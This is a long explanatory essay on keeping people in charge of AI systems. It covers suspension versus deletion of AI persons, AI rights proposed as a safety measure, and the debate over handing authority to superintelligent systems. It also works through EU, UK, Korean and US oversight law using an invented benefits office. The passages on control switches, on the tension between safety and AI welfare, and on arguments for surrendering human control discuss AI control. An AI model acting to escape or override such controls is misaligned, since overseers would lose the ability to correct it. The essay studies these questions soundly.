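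Courts already restrict one party's rights to protect another's. A judge asks whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder restriction would achieve the same aim. If suspending an AI system protects people as well as deleting it would, the judge can approve the suspension and refuse the deletion.

Alexander and Simon compare suspension with quarantine, pre-trial detention and the compulsory treatment of people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. A person in quarantine may have done nothing wrong. The authorities confine them because they might infect others, and must release them when the danger has passed. A person in pre-trial detention may be innocent. In all three cases, the law allows the state to take someone's liberty because of a risk, provided there are safeguards such as a hearing and a review, but it does not allow the state to kill them.

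Suspending an AI system would be easier to justify than any of these, because the system would experience nothing and would not age while suspended, whereas a detained person lives through the detention and never gets the time back.

To decide how many safeguards a suspension needs, Alexander and Simon point to the test that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. A court weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that likelihood, and what the government needs. Officials could reasonably suspend a system before holding a hearing, because a mistaken suspension can be reversed, but they would have to hold the hearing before deleting a system, because deletion is permanent.

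Their proposed procedure follows this order. A trusted monitoring system that is not itself a person would disable an AI system as soon as certain signs of danger appeared. A board of people and AI persons would then decide whether to restore it. Since the suspended system could not speak for itself, a representative it had chosen in advance would argue its case. Reviews would follow at fixed intervals, and the government might have to show each time that no new technique could make the system safe. If the system had already done serious harm, a trial could end in its deletion, but only under the standards that apply to the death penalty.

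This deals with the worry about delay, because nobody has to win an argument before using the switch, but it has other weaknesses. Alexander and Simon concede that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion, and that acting on predicted danger would be controversial. A stored copy is harmless only while nobody steals or restarts it. A machine would also make the first decision, with people reviewing it afterwards, so someone would have to oversee the monitoring system too.

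Balancing rights in this way often leads to the same result as ranking them strictly. For example, if deleting the AI system were the only way to stop the benefits office's 100 wrongful refusals a month, a court weighing the two sides would probably permit it.

The approaches give different answers when harm to people is unlikely. Suppose the stored copy carries a one-in-a-million chance each year that a thief will use it to injure someone. Under a strict ranking, even that small risk to a person's safety outweighs the system's existence. A court weighing rights could tell the office to keep the copy and guard it better. People already accept small risks from one another, as they do by allowing driving. Balancing gives the more sensible answer here, but it takes time, and Alexander and Simon accept that it may leave some risk. The office could sensibly put people first when deciding whether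 to suspend a model, and weigh both sides before deciding whether to delete it.

### Whether rights for AI could make people safer

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the argument about danger around:

1. Companies may build systems with human-level abilities and goals that people do not share.
2. Under existing law, such systems and people would have reason to attack each other.
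3. If the systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict.
4. So giving systems these rights would make people safer.

*Beyond Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the starting position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leads to a bad result for both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

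If trade raises the value of peace to 6, attacking a peaceful partner leaves a side with 4 instead of 6, so neither side has a reason to break the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade makes peace stable once both sides trust it, but it doesn't create that trust.

A serious objection is that a system far more capable than people might gain little from trading with them, and that property would give a hostile system money to use against them. Salib and Goldstein's argument assumes that the gains from trade are far larger than the gains from war, which may not stay true as systems improve. They also propose only the basic private-law rights that companies already have, and justify these rights on the grounds of human safety, not AI welfare.

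A supporter of the ranking principle could accept such rights if people's rights took priority over them. But a contract that people could cancel whenever it suited them would give a system no reason to remain peaceful. For Salib and Goldstein's plan to work, the system would sometimes have to win in court against a person who owed it money. This is incompatible with putting every human interest first, and hard to reconcile even with a strict ranking of rights, because the person has a property right to their money.

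Researchers disagree about how often AI safety and AI welfare would conflict in practice. Long, Sebo and Sims addressed the question in a 2025 paper, *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, and MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, credits them with identifying a structural tension between the two. Safety researchers confine models, watch them and alter their values, and doing this to a person would require a very good reason. *AI Welfare Risks*, a summary of a paper accepted by the journal Philosophical Studies, describes the tension as partial and argues that restricting systems' behaviour and training them by reward and penalty could harm them if they had welfare.

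Caviola and Saad's experts disagreed. Some pointed out that a system whose goals matched people's would need less coercion, and that tools for inspecting a model's workings could help protect both people and systems. Others expected monitoring and shutdown to harm systems, protections for systems to weaken control over them, and the two causes to compete for money and staff. An office doesn't need a ranking if it can find a measure that protects both. The answer to Long, Sebo and Sims's question therefore matters even to someone who would always put people first, because it affects how often they would have to choose between people and systems.

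### Handing decisions to a system that judges better

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about authority, which is a separate matter from rights. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more intelligent than any person. As Mills describes the argument, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

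Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when decisions are life-critical. Amodei also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

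Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that Amodei also accused rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and that Suleyman agreed with him.

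Judging by their statements, these executives disagree more about which tasks to hand over to AI than about who should govern. The distinction between governing and doing a task is useful for cars but not for benefits claims, because deciding a claim is both a task and a way the state exercises power over the claimant.

Suppose the office buys a better model. It would wrongly refuse 20 people a month, while caseworkers deciding alone would wrongly refuse 60. If accuracy is all that matters, the office should let the model decide. Anyone who wants to keep the decisions with caseworkers has to justify the 40 extra mistakes each month to the people who would lose their money.

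Accountability is one possible justification for having a person decide each claim. A caseworker can explain a refusal to a tribunal and lose their job over it, while a model has no job to lose. But the manager who chose the model can also answer for its decisions, so the responsible person doesn't have to be the one who decides each claim. The manager does need enough information and control to answer honestly, rather than just take the blame.

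Consent is a different kind of reason. A stranger may not take over someone's finances uninvited, however well they would manage them. In a democracy, people consent to official power, imperfectly, through legislators they can vote out. Those legislators could let a model decide benefits claims, as Britain's did for computers in 1998, and could later withdraw that permission. A permanent handover would bind people who never had a chance to refuse it. Requiring consent therefore allows an automated benefits office but rules out a handover that nobody can revoke.

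The power to correct mistakes matters even if the model is better on average. The model would still wrongly refuse 20 people, and might refuse the same kind of person every month. A caseworker can help them without outperforming the model on all 10,000 claims, for example by learning from a claimant that the model has the wrong address, or by noticing that everyone with a particular type of pension is losing money. But the more the model outperforms people, the harder it becomes for them to tell its mistakes from correct decisions they don't understand. Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems running them will be too complicated. People could then still have the legal power to overrule a system without knowing when to use it.

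If a system judges better than people do, these reasons give little support for having a person decide every case. They do support giving people authority over whether to use the system, for which decisions and on what terms, and keeping the practical ability to stop using it. A benefits office that has laid off its last experienced caseworkers may still have the right to switch off its model, but it would then have nobody to decide the next month's 10,000 claims.

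## Finding out which oversight duty applies

A deployer that wants to keep people in charge of its model may already have a legal duty to do so. It can find out by asking where the affected people are, what the system helps to decide, whether a person takes part in the decision, and who built the system. The answers interact in ways deployers may not expect. For example, involving a caseworker in the decision to refuse a claim can take the refusal outside the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions, but it does not change the duties under the AI Act.

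### Where the affected people are

The AI Act covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A company in Texas that scores claims for an office in Lisbon therefore has to comply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their files live, so a pensioner who has moved from Lisbon to Morocco is still protected by it.

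Britain has its own version of the GDPR but no general AI law. South Korea has a national AI law, and the rules in the United States vary by state. Suppose the invented benefits office belongs to a public authority in an EU country.

### What the system helps to decide

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The system must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and EU law must require an outside body to assess the product's safety. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, according to *High-risk AI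 systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The Annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This wording is from the copy of the Act published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* is a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes that system as high-risk, and the invented office's model does much the same job.

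A system can be high-risk even if it only flags claims for a person to investigate. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension of a claim, and so affects whether someone gets their money. On this reading, a tool like the one that flags Universal Credit advances in Britain would probably be high-risk if an EU authority used it.

Some systems in the listed areas are not high-risk because they do only narrow or preparatory work. The Commission's examples include translating an application and summarising medical reports that the case handler then reviews. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. Software that only sends each claim to the right department is not on the list at all. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, a listed system is never exempt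 if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses their personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. The office's model almost certainly profiles people in this way.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them in draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. A deployer that departs from the draft should at least record its reasons.

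A simpler program may fall outside the AI Act, which defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from the data it receives how to produce outputs. If officials wrote a fixed rule refusing everyone with savings above €10,000, the program applying it might not meet that definition, even if it refused the same 1,000 people. The claimants would then have to rely on data protection law, which covers any automated processing of personal data.

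### Whether a person takes part

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit claim clearly has such an effect. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions.

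There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A benefits office can seldom use the first, and consent means little when the person needs the money for rent, which leaves authorisation by law. Germany's social code, for example, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under any exception, the person needs safeguards, which usually include the chance to have someone review the decision.

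On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice made it much riskier for deployers to assume, as many do, that they avoid Article 22 if an employee signs the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a bank had then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

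The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the third party receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly and was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would bind the bank, which could not explain the score, but not the agency that understood it.

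By this reasoning, the recommended refusal at the benefits office could be the decision, and the caseworker's approval a formality. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the office both runs the model and issues the refusal, so there is less of a gap in legal protection for a court to close. But if caseworkers approve all 1,000 recommendations, the office would find it hard to argue that they don't draw strongly on them.

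### What counts as taking part

The EU data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, treat a decision as solely automated unless a person's oversight of it is more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the machine's results.

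The UK's Information Commissioner similarly says that reviewers should weigh the recommendation together with other factors and must be able to go against it. California has put its test into a regulation, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud as automated decisions. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part amounted to much more than a symbolic act. The benefits office therefore needs records of what its caseworkers looked at, as well as a rule that they must look.

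By these standards, nominal oversight does not count as taking part in the decision, whoever's name is on the letter.

The tests can show that a person really made the decision, but none sets a minimum number of minutes per case or overrides per month, and none requires the person to be good at finding mistakes. A conscientious caseworker who read every file but missed 90 of the 100 wrong refusals, so that 90 people lost their money, would probably satisfy every test.

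### Changes to the rule in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, one of which would loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rule would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), legislators then took the AI Act changes separately because of deadlines in August 2026, leaving the GDPR changes to move more slowly.

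Member states have shown little enthusiasm for the change to Article 22. Their negotiators received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change's apparent removal from that text. The existing rule stands unless Parliament and the Council both agree to new wording.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the near-ban on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, effective from February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine make most significant decisions alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records, so a British office handling disability claims would still need explicit consent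 or a legal basis to let a machine decide alone. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make benefit decisions, may help to provide that legal basis.

Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. In Britain, this classification determines which safeguards the office owes the claimant, while in the EU it can determine whether the office may make the decision at all.

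### Who built the system

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. The software firm is the provider of the benefits office's model, but the office could become a provider without noticing. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the office took a general-purpose chatbot meant for drafting emails and had it assess claims, the office could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the same obligations as the software firm.

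The chatbot's maker might also have an oversight duty. This depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Commission determines from the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. If these present a system as suitable for almost anything, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of its purpose. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them.

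### What Article 14 asks of the provider

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must address foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, setting and autonomy.

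Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand the system and monitor it.** Overseers must be able to grasp its capacities and limits and detect anomalies. If the model does badly on claims from self-employed people, the software firm has to make sure that caseworkers can find this out.
- **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. The Act mentions systems that make recommendations in particular, which includes the office's model.
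- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 0.8 on a claim is of little use to a caseworker who doesn't know whether it means that 80 in 100 such claimants are ineligible.
- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** In the office, reversing would include undoing a refusal that the claimant has already received.
- **Intervene or stop the system**, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a benefits office, the safe state takes some thought. Halting the model prevents further wrongful refusals, but a claimant with no decision has no money either.

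Paragraph 4 requires the provider to make these things possible but does not oblige anyone to do them. A firm could supply an override function that no caseworker ever used. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a system that sends refusals automatically while someone watches could comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be most damaging. The rule would not apply to a benefits office that only compared a claimant's photograph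 with their identity card, because the Act treats such one-to-one checks differently.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

The deployer's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof, but this is not enough.

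In July 2026 legislators softened a different duty, which applies to AI systems in general. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's *AI literacy*, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 separately requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary training, so the change does not allow managers to skimp on it.

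The office also has to follow the software firm's instructions and monitor how the model runs. If it has reason to think that using the model as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the firm and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This threshold is fairly low, so the office could not justify running the model for another six months by saying it had yet to prove that all 100 refusals were wrong.

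It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A benefits office would be wise to keep them for as long as a claimant can appeal, since a log deleted after seven months can't be used at a hearing two months later.

Public bodies also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database of such systems, and before first use they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, that assessment has to describe the human oversight measures. Anyone using a listed system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people. The claimants who did not know that the model existed would then be told about it, though this would not in itself give them an explanation or a review.

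### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

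Older systems can have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the Act's cut-off date, other units of the same type and model share its grace period until someone significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the Commission's draft guidelines give a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The benefits office could therefore have almost four years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it. A new model, or a major redesign of the present one, could bring that date forward to December 2027.

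Providers are still waiting for most of the technical standards. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. According to Parliament's research service, they published the first in October 2026, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

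DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft European standard on human oversight, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. Its table of contents lists three kinds of measure: review after the event, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists sections on testing for automation bias and on how functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output should work. The standard would give providers much more guidance than the five abilities in Article 14. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guideline on Article 14.

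The draft costs at least €105.20, which is little for a software firm but an odd expense for a claimants' advice centre that wants to know what the firm may soon have to build. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also called for more openness in how these standards are developed, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

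### The argument over the delay

The amending law gives practical reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, several countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules, and compliance was costing more than expected. A firm that designed its oversight tools in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them once the standard appeared. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) reports relief among banks, whose credit scoring is one of the listed uses.

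In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic, because Article 14's wording has not changed and a provider can still satisfy much of it with functions that nobody uses.

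There is a good case for delaying Article 14, which requires engineering that a standard can specify, but a much weaker one for delaying Article 26. An office can give its caseworkers authority to overturn a refusal, and can tell claimants that it uses a model, without a European standard. Overseers depend on what the provider builds, but legislators could have brought in the staffing and notification duties on time and postponed the rest.

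How much the delay harms claimants depends on what the office would have done under the August 2026 deadline. If it would have adopted oversight that catches 60 wrong refusals a month, a 16-month delay would leave 960 people wrongly refused money they would otherwise have received. If its caseworkers would have signed everything without reading it, the delay does claimants no harm.

### South Korea, California and Colorado

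South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI to have people manage and supervise it. High-impact uses include decisions about eligibility for public services. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act broadly resembles the EU's approach, in that the duty depends on what the AI is used for, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

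California's rules work more like the GDPR. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't apply to a business whose staff meet the state's three-part test for human involvement. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only to companies of a certain size, not to government agencies such as a state benefits office.

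Colorado's position is the least settled. Its 2024 AI law would let people appeal some adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time to rework it. A deployer there therefore needs to check the current text before relying on any account of the original.

### The benefits office's duties

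If the office is in an EU country, its most urgent duty is the oldest one, under Article 22 of the GDPR. It has to decide now whether its 1,000 monthly refusals are solely automated. If caseworkers approve them without reading them, the office needs a national law that authorises automated refusals and provides safeguards. Without such a law, it is probably already breaking Article 22, whatever happens to the AI Act's deadlines.

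Article 22 may also apply to the 9,000 claims that the model doesn't recommend refusing. It covers decisions with legal effects, not only refusals, so a claimant whom the model awards too little money might invoke it.

The office should then ask the software firm when it first put this type of model on the market and whether it plans a redesign, because the answers determine which of the AI Act's dates applies. Writing the Article 14 abilities into the next contract would be sensible in any case, because a public authority that waits until 2030 to ask for an override function may have to buy a new system to get one.

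| Duty | Who holds it | What triggers it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solely automated decision without an exception (GDPR, Article 22) | Deployer, and possibly whoever produces the score | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Support staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Use of an AI system | Softened version since 27 July 2026 |
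| Build the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | High-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Have two people confirm a match (Article 14(5)) | Provider sets the measures; deployer may not act without the check | Remote biometric identification, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend, keep logs (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk system | Same dates as Article 14 |
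| Bring older systems into line | Provider and deployer | System intended for public authorities and on the market before the cut-off | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Offer safeguards for automated decisions (UK) | Deployer | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Since February 2026 |
| Have people manage and supervise the system (South Korea) | Operator | High-impact AI | Since 22 January 2026 |
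| Comply with the rules on automated decisions (California) | Larger businesses | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 |
| Offer an appeal with human review where feasible (Colorado, 2024 text) | Deployer | Adverse decision involving a high-risk system | 30 June 2026, unless since amended |

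## Choosing where a person decides, monitors or reviews afterwards

Deployers that know their legal duties still have to choose where in the process to put people. The benefits office could put a caseworker in the loop to approve each refusal, put one on the loop to watch and step in, or check a sample of decisions after claimants have received their letters. In the EU, it would generally need a law authorising automated decisions before letting any take effect without a caseworker.

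| Arrangement | What happens to a wrong refusal | Main reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each decision | It takes effect only if the caseworker misses it | Harm is severe or hard to undo | With too many cases, approval becomes a formality |
| Watch and intervene | It takes effect unless the caseworker spots it in time | Warning signs show which cases need attention | People find it hard to stay alert |
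| Review a sample afterwards | It takes effect, and the office may correct it later | Harm is small or easy to reverse | Most mistakes fall outside the sample |

The office can choose a different kind of oversight for each type of decision. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas a wrong award costs the office money that it can often recover. The office could therefore require a caseworker's approval for each refusal and have caseworkers check only a sample of the other 9,000 claims.

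### Harm, speed, volume and recognisable errors

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the type of oversight to the risk, so that a person approves the AI system's decisions when the risk is high or medium and monitors the system when it is low. In their clinical trial examples, a researcher confirms the AI system's choice of participants, but the software processes reports of minor side effects by itself and passes on only those it can't handle.

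Risk is a sensible starting point, but the office also needs to know whether it can undo the harm. If a claimant is evicted after losing a month's payment, repaying the money won't undo the eviction. Having a caseworker approve decisions before they take effect suits cases where the harm would be irreversible, because a mistake the caseworker catches does no damage.

Some decisions leave no time for a person to act. Baum and Laux's example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct it, though people can adjust its sensitivity in advance. In slower settings, requiring approval can do harm by causing delay, as Kandikatla and Radeljić warn about medical emergencies. If caseworkers had to approve every award, thousands of people whose awards the model got right would wait longer for their money.

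A delay can also be useful. Suppose the office sends awards at once but holds each refusal letter for three days, during which a caseworker can withdraw it. Baum and Laux would count this as real-time monitoring, because the caseworker can still act before the decision takes effect. The delay gives a claimant who qualifies a chance of keeping the money, and does little harm to one who doesn't.

The three days help less when there are more cases. A thousand refusals a month is about 50 per working day. At twenty minutes a file, one caseworker can read 24 in an eight-hour day, so the other 26 refusals would go out unread. If the same caseworker had to approve all 50, each file would get less than ten minutes.

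Extra time doesn't help a caseworker who can't recognise a mistake. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgment without the system from people who depend on it to form a judgment at all. A caseworker with the file and the benefit rules can work out whether someone qualifies, but one who sees only a risk score can't, because everything they know about the claim came from the model. Long use of a system can also erode this independence. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a doctor oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually comes to assess danger by the same signs the system uses. The doctor may then overlook patients the system fails to flag.

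In other cases nobody can recognise a mistake until later. If a model predicts that a claimant will find work within three months, a caseworker can't tell on the first day whether the prediction is wrong. Checking a sample of predictions three months later would show how often the model was right. Reviewing predictions later can therefore be more informative than approving them at the start, although it comes too late for anyone who has already lost money because of a wrong one.

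### Whether monitoring can protect better than approval

Baum and Laux argue that well-prepared monitoring, which they think Article 14 of the AI Act requires, may protect people better than the approval step that the wording of the GDPR seems to call for. Requiring a person's approval before anything happens can be less safe than it looks, because the approval may be a formality. To monitor well, a person has to be able to find mistakes and stop them.

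This compares good monitoring with bad approval, so it doesn't show that monitoring is better when an organisation does both well. A caseworker who reads every refusal carefully has a chance to stop any of the 100 wrong ones, while one who watches a screen depends on some sign that a case needs attention. Baum and Laux also accept that monitoring can be harder than taking part, because the person has to stay alert without being involved in the work and may be out of practice when something goes wrong.

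Monitoring has an advantage when time is short. Suppose the office can pay for only 100 hours of checking a month, which is six minutes for each of 1,000 refusals. If the caseworker could let 700 straightforward refusals through, each of the other 300 could get twenty minutes. But this would protect more claimants only if most of the wrong refusals were among those 300, so the office would need good warning signs, such as missing documents or a type of claim that the model has often got wrong. If the caseworker picked the 300 at random, about 70 of the 100 wrong refusals would go unread.

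The case for monitoring therefore depends on whether the office knows where its model tends to fail. An office with a new model usually doesn't, which is a reason to begin with approval.

### Three layers of oversight

A caseworker who sees one claim at a time will miss some problems however carefully they read. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight.** Someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm.
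- **Systemic oversight.** Someone looks at many outputs over days or weeks, and has the system retrained or changes how people work with it.
- **Compliance oversight.** Someone checks that the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual obligations, and can require changes if it isn't.

In one example, an AI system scores job applicants from recorded interviews. The system transcribes poor recordings badly, and even worse if the applicant's first language isn't English, so suitable people can get low scores. A hiring manager checks the quality of each recording and can ignore the score. A technician watches how scores shift for different groups of applicants and can stop the system. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment and can also stop the system.

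The benefits office could divide the work in the same way. Suppose 40 of its 100 wrong refusals each month go to self-employed people because the model misreads irregular incomes. A caseworker would see about two of these a day among 50 refusals, and might correct both without suspecting a common cause. An analyst who compared refusals across types of claim could find the pattern within a month and ask the software firm to fix it. The fix would prevent 40 wrong refusals a month without anyone finding them one by one. The compliance officer would consider whether the pattern was unlawful discrimination and whether the office had to suspend the model in the meantime.

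The analyst can't tell from a table which self-employed claimants qualify. Until the firm repairs the model, caseworkers would have to read every refusal in that group. The office would also have to reopen old cases because, as Baum and Laux point out, periodic review changes only a system's future decisions. Someone who lost a claim in March gains nothing from a model that works properly in May unless the office goes back to the file.

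Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring example, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The benefits office could reduce this risk by writing down who must act on which warning sign. For instance, the analyst might have to suspend automatic processing if the refusal rate for any type of claim doubled within a week.

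### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organisation can change the arrangement as it gains experience with a system. A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 does this in stages. An AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review:

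1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient can use it.
2. From then until the 500th patient, the system's prescriptions take effect and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Acne is a fairly good subject for such an experiment. A patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin, so a physician who finds a mistake a few days later can still do something about it.

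The company can't skip a stage on its own. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, requires Nolla to follow the oversight methods in its safety protocol, and any change needs the written consent of all parties, including the state. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude its liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, so the company has a financial reason to keep looking for mistakes after the physician stops checking every prescription. The state also says that the agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

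### What should permit each step

By the hundredth patient, a physician has looked at 100 prescriptions. Whether to move on should depend on what the physician found.

Even 100 patients without a mistake would leave some doubt, because a system that made mistakes in 3% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of that result. If it then treated 400 more patients at the same error rate, about 12 would get the wrong prescription before a physician looked. A run of 500 patients without a mistake would be stronger evidence, because a system would need an error rate of about 0.6% to have the same one-in-twenty chance.

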